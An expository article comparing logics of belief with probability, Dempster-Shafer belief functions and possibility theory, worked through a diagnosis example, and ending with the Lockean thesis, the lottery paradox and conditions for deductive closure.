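# Symbolic and quantitative approaches to uncertainty: how logics of belief relate to possibility theory, belief functions and probabilistic logic

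## What do logics of belief and numerical measures of uncertainty each represent?

Symbolic and quantitative approaches to uncertainty are two families of formal methods for describing what an agent, such as a person or a computer program, believes when its information is incomplete. In a symbolic approach, typically a logic of belief, the agent believes a claim is true, believes it is false, or suspends judgement. In a quantitative approach, the agent has a degree of confidence in the claim, usually a number between 0 and 1.

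*An elementary belief function logic* (Dubois, Godo and Prade, 2023) treats logics of belief and numerical measures of uncertainty as two distinct lines of research. The first grew out of modal logic, in which a special symbol marks what an agent knows or believes. The second attaches numbers to sets of possible situations, and researchers disagree about the rules those numbers obey. Probability is the familiar choice. Dempster-Shafer belief functions allow evidence to support a group of possibilities without supporting any one of them in particular. Possibility theory grades possibilities by how little surprise they would cause, and takes the maximum of the grades where probability would add. Probabilistic logic keeps ordinary probability but starts from the probabilities of only a few sentences, so the probability of any other sentence can often be determined only to within an interval.

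Anyone who accepts both outright beliefs and degrees of confidence has to explain how the two are related. Genin's *Full & Partial Belief* calls this problem thorny. For example, a physician who is 70 per cent confident that a patient has flu still has to decide whether to write "flu" on the chart.

### States, propositions and outright belief

A patient has a runny nose and a headache, and we assume that the cause is exactly one of flu (F), a cold (C) or an allergy (A). Each of these is a state, meaning one complete way things might be, and exactly one state is actual. A state only has to be complete about the questions that matter at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who wants to know who will be the next mayor of Vienna and does not care whether the winner is left-handed, so her states can leave out handedness.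 The physician's states can leave out the strain of flu, though a virologist would split F into several states.

A proposition is the set of states in which a given sentence is true. "The patient has flu" is the set {F}, "the patient has a viral infection" is {F, C}, and "the patient does not have flu" is {C, A}. Three states yield eight propositions, from the empty set, which is true in no state and so impossible, to the full set {F, C, A}, which is true in every state. Logical words become operations on sets: "and" is intersection, "or" is union, and "not" is complement. One proposition entails another when it is a subset of it. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same states express the same proposition, so an agent who believes one counts as believing the other, even if she has never noticed that they are equivalent. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. Real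 people do not meet it, but most formal models of belief, including the numerical ones, assume it.

An agent's epistemic state is the non-empty set of states that the agent has not ruled out. If the physician has ruled out allergy after a negative skin test, her epistemic state is E = {F, C}. She believes a proposition when it holds in every state in E, that is, when E is a subset of it. So she believes {F, C}, disbelieves {A}, and suspends judgement on {F}. Her belief set is the set of all propositions she believes. A smaller E means more information. With a single state in E, she would believe or disbelieve every proposition, while with all three she would believe only what is true in every state.

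A belief set that comes from an epistemic state E in this way is closed under conjunction, meaning that an agent who believes two propositions also believes their conjunction. This holds because if E lies inside the sets for both propositions, it also lies inside their intersection. Beliefs selected by a probability threshold do not generally have this property.

Logicians write outright belief with a box. If p is an ordinary sentence, □p is the sentence that the agent believes p. *A Crash Course on Generalized Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois and Prade, 2018) defines □p as true in an epistemic state E exactly when p is true in every state in E. The word "not" can go outside or inside the box: ¬□p means that the agent does not believe p, while □¬p means that the agent believes not-p. The physician with E = {F, C} does not believe that the patient has flu, but does not believe that the patient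 doesn't have flu either. The same physician believes that the patient doesn't have an allergy, and so also does not believe that the patient has one. The difference between ¬□p and □¬p disappears only when E contains a single state, because an agent with complete information who does not believe p must believe not-p.

A list of believed sentences without the box cannot distinguish not believing p from believing ¬p, since the only available negation is ¬p. Dubois points out in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States* that it also cannot distinguish believing a disjunction from believing one of its parts. The physician believes "flu or cold" but believes neither flu nor cold, so □(flu or cold) is true and "□flu or □cold" is false, yet without the box both are written "flu or cold". The diamond, ◇p, is short for ¬□¬p and means that the agent has not ruled p out. Ignorance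 about p is then ◇p together with ◇¬p. Sentences like these, in which the box applies only to ordinary sentences and never to sentences that already contain a box, make up the language of minimal epistemic logic (MEL), which Mohua Banerjee and Didier Dubois devised for reasoning about incomplete information.

Dubois and colleagues object to treating "unknown" as a third truth value, as several twentieth-century logicians did, because true and false belong to the proposition, whereas "unknown" describes somebody's information about it. The objection is strong, because no truth table for "unknown" can be right. The physician does not know whether the patient has flu or whether the patient has a cold, but she believes "flu or cold". "Flu or flu" also joins two unknowns, yet it stays unknown. Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic has to assign one value to every such pair, and it assigns "unknown",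 so even "flu or not flu" comes out as unknown.

### Degrees of confidence

A graded measure of confidence assigns to every proposition a number from 0 to 1. Dubois and Prade require only that the impossible proposition gets 0, the certain one gets 1, and the function is monotone, meaning that a proposition never gets a higher number than one it entails. For example, the physician cannot be surer of "flu" than of "flu or cold". These conditions are nearly uncontroversial, but they leave open the substantive question of how confidence in "this or that" depends on confidence in each part. Probability, belief functions and possibility theory differ on this question.

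#### Probability

A probability function P is additive: if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. Distributing a total of 1 over the states therefore determines the probability of every proposition. If the physician gives 0.7 to F, 0.2 to C and 0.1 to A, then "flu or cold" must get 0.9 and "not flu" must get 0.3. One traditional interpretation takes a proposition's probability to be the most an agent would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the proposition is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such prices as a way of measuring degrees of belief and not as the degrees themselves, because caution about money, or a wish to insure against a bad outcome, can change the price without changing the agent's confidence. Probability also has a developed theory of rational decision, and none of its rivals has one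 of comparable standing.

Additivity requires the probabilities of a proposition and its negation to sum to 1. A person who knows nothing about a battered coin from an excavation and a person who has tested a new coin thousands of times and found it fair will therefore both give heads 0.5 if they treat the two sides alike. The number reflects the balance of the evidence but not its amount. Brian Skyrms and Hannes Leitgeb have replied that the difference shows up in how the probabilities respond to new evidence, since a few tosses could change the first person's probability a lot but would hardly change the second's. Others keep additive functions but represent an agent by a set of them, called a credal set, which contains every probability function compatible with given bounds. For the ancient coin, the functions in the set could give heads every value from 0 to 1, while for the tested coin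 they all give it 0.5.

#### Belief functions

Dempster-Shafer theory starts one step earlier, with a mass function m. This distributes a total weight of 1 over non-empty sets of states, where probability distributes it over single states. The weight m(E) is support for the set E and for nothing narrower. If a set has positive mass it is a focal set. Two numbers then belong to each proposition X:

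- Bel(X), its degree of belief, is the total mass of the focal sets that lie inside X.
- Pl(X), its plausibility, is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap X.

A focal set either overlaps X or lies inside the complement of X, so Pl(X) = 1 − Bel(not-X). Belief is the support that X already has, and plausibility is the support X would have if all the undecided evidence turned out to support it.

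Dubois illustrates belief functions with an unreliable witness who reports that the truth is in some set E. With probability q she knows nothing and has made the report up. If she does know the truth, she lies with probability p. She therefore knows the truth and reports it with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and that mass goes to E. She knows the truth and lies with probability p(1 − q), and that mass goes to the complement of E. The remaining mass, q, goes to the set of all states, because a made-up report carries no information. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the masses are 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2, so Bel(E) is 0.72 and Pl(E) is 0.92. The difference of 0.2 is the probability that the witness knew nothing.

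Belief functions represent the two coins differently. For the excavated coin, all the mass is on {heads, tails}, so heads and tails each have belief 0 and plausibility 1. For the tested coin, heads and tails each have mass 0.5, so each has belief and plausibility 0.5. When every focal set contains just one state, as with the tested coin, belief and plausibility are equal and form a probability measure.

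#### Possibility theory

A possibility distribution π gives each state a degree between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the agent rules the state out and 1 means that the agent considers it fully possible. At least one state must have degree 1, because otherwise the agent would find every state at least somewhat implausible. Several states may have degree 1 at once, since the degrees need not sum to 1. The possibility Π(X) of a proposition X is the highest degree of any state in which X is true. Its necessity is N(X) = 1 − Π(not-X), so X is necessary to the extent that every state in which it is false is implausible.

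It follows that Π("X or Y") is the larger of Π(X) and Π(Y), and that N("X and Y") is the smaller of N(X) and N(Y). Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, explain how this differs from probability. If not-X has probability 0, then X has probability 1, but if not-X has necessity 0, the agent may still have no certainty of X. An agent can be somewhat certain of X only if X is fully possible, so she can never be somewhat certain of both X and not-X.

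These definitions require only comparing degrees and reversing the scale, so an ordered list of labels such as "excluded", "surprising" and "normal" would work as well as numbers. If the only degrees are 0 and 1, a distribution just picks out an epistemic state E. N(X) is then 1 when E lies inside X, the condition for □X, and Π(X) is 1 when E overlaps X, the condition for ◇X.

Possibility theory is too coarse to distinguish a coin that has been tested and found fair from one about which nothing is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the natural assignment for a fair coin is possibility 1 for heads and 1 for tails, and that no partial attitude to both sides is available. One would assign the same values to the unknown coin. A single probability function also fails to distinguish the two coins, but it does so by giving the unknown coin the values that suit the tested one,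 whereas possibility theory describes the tested coin as if it were unknown.

### The diagnosis in numbers

Go back to the patient, and suppose that there was no skin test. The physician has two pieces of evidence. A rapid flu test is positive, but she thinks the kit only has a 0.5 chance of working properly. The patient also has a fever, and she thinks that there is a 0.6 chance, whether or not the kit works, that this is a reliable sign of a viral infection. If the kit works, the patient has flu. If it does not, its result is worthless and she falls back on the fever, which narrows things down to flu or a cold with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the remaining 0.2 both pieces of evidence fail her and she can exclude nothing. The mass function is

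m({F}) = 0.5, m({F, C}) = 0.3, m({F, C, A}) = 0.2.

The belief in a proposition is the sum of the masses on its subsets. The belief in {F, C} is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, from the masses on {F} and {F, C}. The belief in {F, A} is 0.5, because only the mass on {F} counts, and the belief in {C} is 0. The plausibility of a proposition is the sum of the masses on all sets that overlap it. {C} overlaps {F, C} and {F, C, A}, so its plausibility is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. {A} overlaps only {F, C, A}, so its plausibility is 0.2.

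Necessity is calculated separately, from possibility degrees of 1 for flu, 0.5 for a cold and 0.2 for an allergy. The possibility of {C, A} is the larger of 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.5, so the necessity of flu is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The only state outside {F, C} is A, so the necessity of {F, C} is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Necessity equals belief for all eight propositions. The last column has the probabilities that follow from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

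| Proposition | Set | Bel | N | Pl | Π | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| impossible | ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| flu | {F} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| cold | {C} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| allergy | {A} | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| flu or cold | {F, C} | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| flu or allergy | {F, A} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| cold or allergy | {C, A} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| certain | {F, C, A} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

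The numbers coincide because the three focal sets lie one inside the next; with other masses they need not.

The rows for cold and allergy show the difference between disbelief and lack of belief in graded form. Both have belief 0 because the physician has no evidence specifically for either. This does not amount to rejecting them, though she has evidence of strength 0.5 against a cold and 0.8 against an allergy. A probability of 0 for a cold would have meant certainty that the patient does not have one. Genin reports that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the usual scale as running from disproof to proof, and the alternative, which Cohen traced to Francis Bacon, as running from no proof to proof.

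Belief is also not additive here. Flu has 0.5 and cold has 0, but "flu or cold" has 0.8, because the fever supports the pair without supporting either illness individually. A probability function has to divide such shared support among the individual illnesses. The physician could reach probabilities of 0.7 for flu, 0.2 for a cold and 0.1 for an allergy by dividing the 0.3 on {F, C} into 0.2 for flu and 0.1 for a cold, and the 0.2 on the full set equally between a cold and an allergy. The result is compatible with her evidence because each probability in the table lies between the belief and the plausibility of the same proposition. Infinitely many other probability functions are also compatible, and neither the test nor the fever favours this one over the rest. All the compatible functions together form the credal set for her bounds.

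### How the theories arose

George Boole, in *Laws of Thought* (1854), and Augustus De Morgan attached probabilities to logical formulas and tried to derive the probabilities of other formulas from them. This method often gives an interval rather than a single number, and it can fail if the starting probabilities are incompatible. According to Dubois and Prade, logic and probability separated in the early twentieth century. Logicians worked on the foundations of mathematics, statisticians used probability to describe data, and those who still interpreted probabilities as degrees of belief assumed that the degrees must be additive. Logics of belief had a separate origin in the modal logic of Georg Henrik von Wright and Jaakko Hintikka, and represented outright belief without numbers.

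In 1949 the English economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a non-additive measure of expectations, which he called potential surprise. His degree of surprise at an event is what possibility theory now calls the necessity of its opposite. Cohen reached much the same rules in 1977 from the law courts, arguing that a conviction requires proving guilt by argument, which statistics alone cannot do. In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967), the statistician Arthur Dempster took probabilities over one set of possibilities, let each possibility correspond to several members of another set, and derived upper and lower probabilities for the second set. The physician's calculation has this form, because her probabilities concern whether the kit and the fever are reliable, and each answer leaves one or more diagnoses open. Glenn Shafer turned Dempster's construction into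 a general account of evidence in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). He also found belief-function ideas in eighteenth-century writing on the reliability of testimony.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, introduced possibility theory under that name in 1978, apparently without drawing on Shackle. He was concerned with vague language. If we know only that Sophia is tall, the possibility that she measures 178 centimetres is the degree to which 178 centimetres counts as tall. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade separated the theory from its linguistic origins and built it around the paired measures of possibility and necessity in a 1988 book. From the late 1980s they also developed a logic that attaches degrees of certainty to sentences. By then Zadeh had noticed that his possibility measures were related to Shafer's belief functions and to upper and lower probabilities.

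## How do probability, belief functions and possibility fit into one another?

Belief functions are the broadest of the three frameworks, and both probability and necessity come from limiting which sets of states may receive mass.

If every focal set contains a single state, as with the tested coin, the belief function is a probability function. If instead the focal sets are nested, the mass function is called consonant, its belief function is a necessity measure, and its plausibility function is a possibility measure. Two different single-state sets cannot be nested, so a belief function is both a probability and a necessity measure only when the agent is certain of one particular state.

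Many mass functions meet neither condition. Suppose the unreliable witness reports that the patient has a viral infection, which puts 0.72 on {F, C}, 0.08 on {A} and 0.2 on the full set. Belief in an infection is 0.72 and belief in its negation, allergy, is 0.08. These add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so the belief function is not a probability function. It is not a necessity measure either, because no necessity measure gives a positive degree to both a proposition and its negation.

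### Why nesting gives the minimum rule

The rule that N("A and B") is the smaller of N(A) and N(B) follows from the nesting. List the focal sets from smallest to largest as E₁, E₂, ..., Eₙ, so that each contains the one before. If Eₖ is the largest of them that lies inside A, then all the smaller ones lie inside A too, and

Bel(A) = m(E₁) + ... + m(Eₖ).

Bel(B) is the same kind of sum, stopping at some Eⱼ. (If no focal set lies inside a proposition, its sum is 0.) A focal set lies inside "A and B" exactly when it lies inside both A and B, so the sum for the conjunction stops at whichever of Eₖ and Eⱼ comes first. This is the smaller of the two sums, so Bel("A and B") = min(Bel(A), Bel(B)).

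Conversely, the minimum rule fails if the focal sets are not nested. Suppose D and E are focal sets and neither contains the other. Every focal set inside their intersection counts towards Bel(D), and so does D itself, which is not inside the intersection. Belief in the intersection is therefore lower than Bel(D) by at least m(D). It is likewise lower than Bel(E), so it cannot equal the minimum of the two. The rule therefore holds for all propositions if and only if the focal sets are nested. The theorem is from Shafer's 1976 book, and Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, use it to identify possibility measures with consonant plausibility functions.

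A consonant mass function and a possibility distribution contain the same information. A state's possibility degree is the sum of the masses of the focal sets that contain it. A cold belongs to {F, C} and to the full set, so its degree is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Ranking the states by degree and subtracting from each degree the next one down gives back the masses. The physician's degrees were 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so {F} gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, {F, C} gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the full set gets the remaining 0.2.

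### Lower bounds and credal sets

In *A new approach to updating beliefs*, which dates from 1990, Fagin and Halpern (2013) state the theorem that links belief functions to ordinary probability. Bel(X) is the lowest probability that any function in the credal set for Bel gives to X, and Pl(X) is the highest.

The proof is short when there are finitely many states. Distributing the mass of each focal set among its members, in any proportions, gives a probability function P. P(X) is never below Bel(X), because all the mass of a focal set inside X stays on states in X. P(X) equals Bel(X) when each focal set not contained in X has all its mass assigned to one of its members outside X. For instance, the physician can bring the probability of flu down to 0.5 by assigning the 0.3 on {F, C} to a cold and the 0.2 on the full set to an allergy.

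Every necessity measure is a belief function, so a necessity measure N and a possibility measure Π can also serve as lower and upper bounds on a probability measure P. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, write this relation as N ≤ P ≤ Π and trace it to Zadeh's remark that what is possible may not be probable. They add that what is probable should be possible, and what is certain should be probable.

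The converse of the theorem is false, as an example with three states shows. Suppose we know only that none of the three illnesses has a probability above 0.5. Any one illness might have probability 0, so the lower bound for each is 0. Any two together must have a probability of at least 0.5, since the third has at most 0.5. If these bounds came from a mass function, each single illness would have mass 0 and each pair would have mass 0.5. The pairs would then have a total mass of 1.5, so the full set would need a mass of −0.5, which no mass function allows.

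The bounds themselves are sensible. In Peter Walley's theory of lower probabilities, as Shafer describes it in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, a lower bound is the most a person will pay for a ticket that returns $1 if the proposition is true. Somebody with the bounds above would pay 50 cents for a ticket on each pair of illnesses. The three tickets together cost $1.50 and always return $2, because every illness belongs to two of the pairs. Walley's theory allows these prices but the theory of belief functions does not, so lower probabilities are a wider class than belief functions.

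Credal sets are more general still, because different sets can have the same lower bounds. In an example from Fagin and Halpern, two states a and b are known to have equal probabilities, somewhere between ¼ and ½. The lower bounds form a belief function, with belief ¼ and plausibility ½ for each state. But the credal set for that belief function also contains the probability function that assigns ½ to a and ¼ to b, so the information that the two probabilities are equal is lost.

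### Does belief bound a hidden probability?

The theorem about credal sets is settled mathematics, but people disagree about whether the probabilities in the credal set represent anything.

Belief and plausibility sometimes clearly bound an unknown probability. If a clinic has 100 old records, of which 50 are marked "flu", 30 are marked "flu or cold" and 20 are blank, dividing these counts by 100 gives exactly the physician's masses. A definite but unknown share of the patients had flu, and belief and plausibility bound it between 0.5 and 1. Dubois and Prade interpret belief functions this way for imprecise measurements. Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, calls the credal-set reading rather controversial in general, but also reports that estimating a distribution from partly missing data yields a credal set of exactly this type.

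Shafer thinks that in most of their uses, belief functions do not bound an unknown probability. In his example, a woman called Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like her have proved reliable 90 per cent of the time, so he believes to degree 0.9 that the tree fell. The 0.9 is the frequency with which earlier witnesses were reliable about other things, and nobody has a frequency of fallen trees for it to bound. The credal set can still be defined, but for Shafer it has "no conceptual significance". He says he chose the name "belief function" to keep people from reading the numbers as probability bounds. On this view, the physician's 0.5 for flu is the chance that her kit works, and there is no unknown probability of flu for which it is a lower bound.

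Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, asked why anyone should want the probability that the evidence proves a claim rather than the probability that the claim is true. Shafer answers that sometimes the second probability doesn't exist, or at least nobody can construct it convincingly. Enrique Ruspini had assumed the missing probabilities in a model that covers whether the tree fell and what Betty would say in either case, and in that model Bel does bound a probability. Shafer objects that we have no evidence for these extra numbers, but grants that if we did, Pearl's question would be a good one. This seems to me to settle when Pearl's objection applies, but not how often people lack usable background frequencies. A physician often knows roughly how common flu is in January, and then there is a strong case for using a plain probability.

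Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, argue that a belief function can soundly be read either as a generalised probability or as a representation of evidence, but that people run into trouble when they switch between the two readings within one problem. Under the first reading, it makes sense to update the belief function when new information arrives. Under the second, it makes sense to combine it with other evidence by Dempster's rule, which multiplies the masses from independent sources and assigns each product to the intersection of the two focal sets.

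Two cases show why the operations aren't interchangeable. Suppose the physician runs two independent flu kits, each with a 0.5 chance of working, and both give positive results. At least one of them works with probability 0.75, so her belief in flu should rise to 0.75, which is also what Dempster's rule gives. Now suppose two surveys of the same clinic each find that at least half the patients have flu. Together they still show only that at least half do, and applying Dempster's rule to the two bounds would give an unjustified 0.75.

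Halpern and Fagin trace the theory's well-known anomalies to this kind of confusion. One is the three prisoners puzzle, in which a jailer's uninformative answer seems to raise a prisoner's chance of survival from one third to one half. Shafer's own account of the puzzle comes close to theirs. He says that the one third is the chance in a random draw, so the problem should be treated with probability bounds, and the conditions for Dempster's rule do not hold.

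### Smets's two levels

Philippe Smets consistently interpreted belief functions as representing evidence and gave probability a separate role. *The transferable belief model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) sets out his approach in full. An agent holds beliefs at a "credal" level, as masses with no probability behind them. When she has to act, she turns the masses into a probability function at a "pignistic" level, from the Latin for a wager, and uses it to maximise expected utility. Smets accepts the old argument that a person whose betting rates are not additive can be made to lose money for certain, but denies that it requires beliefs to be additive.

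The conversion splits each mass equally among the states in its focal set:

BetP(s) = the sum of m(E)/|E| over all focal sets E that contain s,

where |E| is the number of states in E. The physician's 0.5 on {F} goes entirely to flu, her 0.3 on {F, C} gives 0.15 each to flu and a cold, and her 0.2 on the full set gives 0.067 to each illness. The betting probabilities are therefore about 0.717 for flu, 0.217 for a cold and 0.067 for an allergy.

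*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) reports that Smets's argument for the equal split rests on linearity. If one mass function is a weighted average of two others, its betting probability should be the same weighted average of theirs. Every mass function is a weighted average of functions that put all their mass on one set, so we only need to choose betting probabilities for those functions. If we also require that states the evidence does not distinguish get equal probability, we must divide the mass equally among the states in the set.

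That last requirement is the weak point, because it depends on how finely the states are divided. If a virologist splits flu into two strains, flu accounts for two of the three states in what used to be {F, C} and two of the four in the full set. Its betting probability rises to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, although nobody has learned anything about the patient and belief in flu is still 0.5. Smets's solution was to have the agent choose a "betting frame" before computing anything. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) calls this choice a critical but often overlooked design issue. The same review describes a rival conversion, which makes each state's probability proportional to its plausibility. For the physician it gives about 0.588, 0.294 and 0.118, but splitting flu into two strains still raises its probability, from 0.588 to 0.741.

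Smets's model also has no parameter for aversion to ambiguity. The betting probability of heads is 0.5 for both the tested coin and the excavated one, so his agent must be indifferent between betting on the two, although many people would prefer the tested coin. Shafer rejects the pignistic level altogether because he thinks we should not pretend to have evidence we lack in order to make our decisions look tidier.

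Smets separated all this from cases in which a real but unknown chance exists. In *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* he considers an agent who knows only that the chances lie in a certain set, and concludes that she should bet as if every probability function in that set were equally likely. For the physician's credal set, this gives about 0.704 for flu, 0.204 for a cold and 0.092 for an allergy. The bounds are the same as before but the bets differ, so the choice of interpretation has practical consequences even within Smets's own theory.

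### What each translation loses

The betting probability alone does not determine the masses it came from, because many mass functions give the same betting probability. For example, putting 0.717, 0.217 and 0.067 directly on the three single illnesses would lead to the same bets as the physician's nested masses. But exactly one of these mass functions is consonant, so somebody who knew that her focal sets were nested could recover her masses.

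The right method for converting probabilities to possibilities depends on where the probabilities came from. If they are well-supported frequencies, they contain all the available information, and it is sensible to lose as little of it as possible. The conversion then uses the lowest possibility degrees that keep Π(X) at or above P(X) for every X and rank the states in the same order. Each state's degree is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the less probable states. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the degrees are 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The degree for a cold cannot be lower than 0.3, because it is also the possibility of "cold or allergy", which has probability 0.3.

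Dividing each probability by the largest, though it looks more natural, can give an event a possibility below its probability. Here it gives possibilities of 1, 0.286 and 0.143, so "cold or allergy" has a possibility of 0.286 but a probability of 0.3. Dubois and Prade prove that with three states this failure occurs exactly when the largest probability, p, is above 0.5 and the second largest is below p(1 − p). In this example, the second largest is 0.2, just under 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

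Even the tightest possibility distribution contains less information than the original probabilities. If its degrees are read as bounds, the probability of a cold could be anything from 0 to 0.3, and flu could be certain. A reader can recover the exact probabilities only by knowing which formula produced the degrees and subtracting neighbouring degrees.

Dubois and colleagues argue for the opposite policy with betting rates. An agent's bets are only partial evidence of what she believes, so an observer should attribute to her no more belief than the bets require. Among all the mass functions with a given betting probability, the least committed is consonant. It gives each state s a possibility degree equal to the sum, over all states t, of the smaller of p(s) and p(t), where p is the betting probability. If an agent bets at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the degrees are 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The physician's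 betting probabilities of 0.717, 0.217 and 0.067 give back her original degrees of 1, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Translation | Flu | Cold | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's masses to betting probability | 0.717 | 0.217 | 0.067 |
| Frequencies 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 to tightest possibility | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Betting rates 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 to least committed possibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Converting a mass function whose focal sets are not nested into a possibility measure loses information, and there is generally no unique best way to do it. The witness's report put 0.72 on {F, C}, 0.08 on {A} and 0.2 on the full set. Moving the 0.08 to the full set makes the focal sets nested and keeps the 0.72 for an infection, but belief in an allergy drops from 0.08 to 0 and the plausibility of an infection rises from 0.92 to 1. Moving the 0.72 instead would keep the 0.08 but lose nearly all the evidence from the witness.

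## Is believing something the same as being confident enough in it?

The Lockean thesis is the simplest way to connect degrees of confidence with outright belief. It holds that one should believe exactly the propositions whose probability reaches a threshold λ. Richard Foley named the thesis in 1992, after finding hints of it in John Locke. The threshold has to be above 0.5, since at 0.5 an agent would believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it won't. A physician who gives flu a probability of 0.7 believes the patient has flu if her threshold is 0.65 and leaves the question open if it is 0.75.

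Philosophers disagree about where the threshold lies. Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, list proposals from about 0.62 to 0.99, including 0.9, which legal scholars have recommended as a reading of "beyond reasonable doubt". Kenny Easwaran derives the threshold from how good it is to be right and how bad it is to be wrong. If a true belief has value ρ and a false one has value −ω, believing X has positive expected value when ρP(X) is greater than ω(1 − P(X)), that is, when P(X) is above ω/(ρ + ω). If a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 0.75.

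A proposition is at least as probable as anything that entails it, so a Lockean agent believes whatever follows from any single belief of hers. But she might not believe what follows only from several of her beliefs together.

### The lottery and the preface

*Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg, 2013), which dates from 1997, restates the lottery paradox that Kyburg first published in 1961. Take a fair lottery with 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins, and an agent who believes anything with a probability of at least 0.99. Each ticket has a probability of 0.99 of losing, so she believes of each ticket that it will lose. She is also certain that one of them will win. Her 101 beliefs cannot all be true, and if they were closed under conjunction she would believe a contradiction. Closure already fails with two tickets, since "tickets 1 and 2 will both lose" has a probability of only 0.98. A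 higher threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises at 0.999 with 1,000 tickets.

John Pollock blamed the paradox on competition between the tickets, since if one loses, each of the others becomes a little more likely to win. But Makinson published a similar puzzle without any competition in 1965, and he returns to it in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*. An author has checked and believes every claim in her book, but she sensibly writes in the preface that some errors must remain. Suppose that the claims are independent and that each has a probability of 0.99. With 100 claims, the probability that all are true is about 0.37. With 459 claims, the probability of at least one error passes 0.99, so an author who believes anything with a probability of at least 0.99 believes every claim and also believes that at least one is false. Kyburg credits Scott Goodwin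 and Eric Neufeld with showing that many real state lotteries also give rise to the lottery paradox, even though their tickets are independent.

Several philosophers kept the threshold and added conditions to restore consistency. Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a statement only if it is more probable than every statement that conflicts with it. In a fair lottery, this stops the agent from believing of any particular ticket that it will lose. But Kyburg points out that the problem returns if the tickets have slightly different chances. The agent accepts that the least likely ticket will lose, then, taking that for granted, that the next least likely will lose, and so on. She ends up accepting that the most likely ticket will win, though its probability may be barely above one in a hundred. Another option is to go through the statements one at a time and accept each probable one that is consistent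 with those already accepted. Then her beliefs depend on the order, and she expects whichever ticket she considers last to win.

### Closure at every threshold

Replacing the probability with a belief function does not restore closure. Suppose that one test excludes an allergy if it works and another excludes a cold if it works. The physician thinks that each test works with probability 0.6 and that both work with probability 0.2, and she is certain that at least one does. Her masses are then

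m({F, C}) = 0.4, m({F, A}) = 0.4, m({F}) = 0.2.

The belief in {F, C} is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and so is the belief in {F, A}. Their conjunction is {F}, whose belief is only 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, she believes the patient doesn't have an allergy and believes the patient doesn't have a cold, but she doesn't believe the patient has flu, the only illness left.

Dubois and Prade ask which measures avoid this wherever the threshold lies. Let g be any graded measure of confidence. They require that if g(A) and g(B) both reach a threshold β, then g("A and B") reaches it too. If this holds for every β, it holds when β is the smaller of g(A) and g(B). Both propositions reach that β, so g("A and B") is at least the smaller of the two numbers. It also cannot be higher than either, because a conjunction entails each of its parts. Therefore

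g("A and B") = min(g(A), g(B)),

which is the rule for necessity.

With finitely many states, this rule makes g a necessity measure. Any proposition A other than the certain one is the conjunction of the propositions "the actual state is not s" for the states s outside A, so g(A) is the lowest degree among them. Setting π(s) to 1 minus the degree of "the actual state is not s" gives a possibility distribution whose necessity measure is g. At least one state has π(s) = 1, because the impossible proposition has degree 0.

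A threshold on necessity always determines an epistemic state. With the physician's original evidence (the flu kit and the fever), the epistemic state is {F} for thresholds up to 0.5, {F, C} for thresholds above 0.5 and up to 0.8, and the set of all three states for thresholds above 0.8. Dubois and Prade conclude that possibility theory seems to be the only setting that accounts for accepted belief.

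The conclusion depends on requiring closure at every threshold. If the threshold shifts with the stakes and closure is a law of belief, closure should hold wherever the threshold moves. But an agent with only one threshold needs closure only there, which is a much weaker requirement. The probability distribution 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 does not define a necessity measure, yet at a threshold of 0.65 it gives closed beliefs.

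### Closure at one threshold

In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) prove exactly when a probability and a threshold λ give a deductively closed belief set. They assume finitely many states, each with positive probability. Let λ* be the smallest probability of any proposition that is at least λ. Raising the threshold from λ to λ* changes no beliefs. The belief set is closed if and only if some proposition B has probability λ* and each state in B is more probable than all the states outside B combined. B is then the strongest belief, and the agent believes exactly the propositions that B entails.

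The condition is sufficient because any proposition X that leaves out a state of B is less probable than B. X loses at least that state and gains at most everything outside B, which is less probable than the state. So P(X) is below λ*, and the agent does not believe X. Everything she believes therefore contains B. The condition is also necessary. Suppose that the beliefs are closed with B as the strongest, and that some state s in B is no more probable than everything outside B. Then the proposition "the actual state is not s" has a probability of at least λ*, so the agent believes it, although B does not entail it. This contradicts the assumption that B is the strongest belief.

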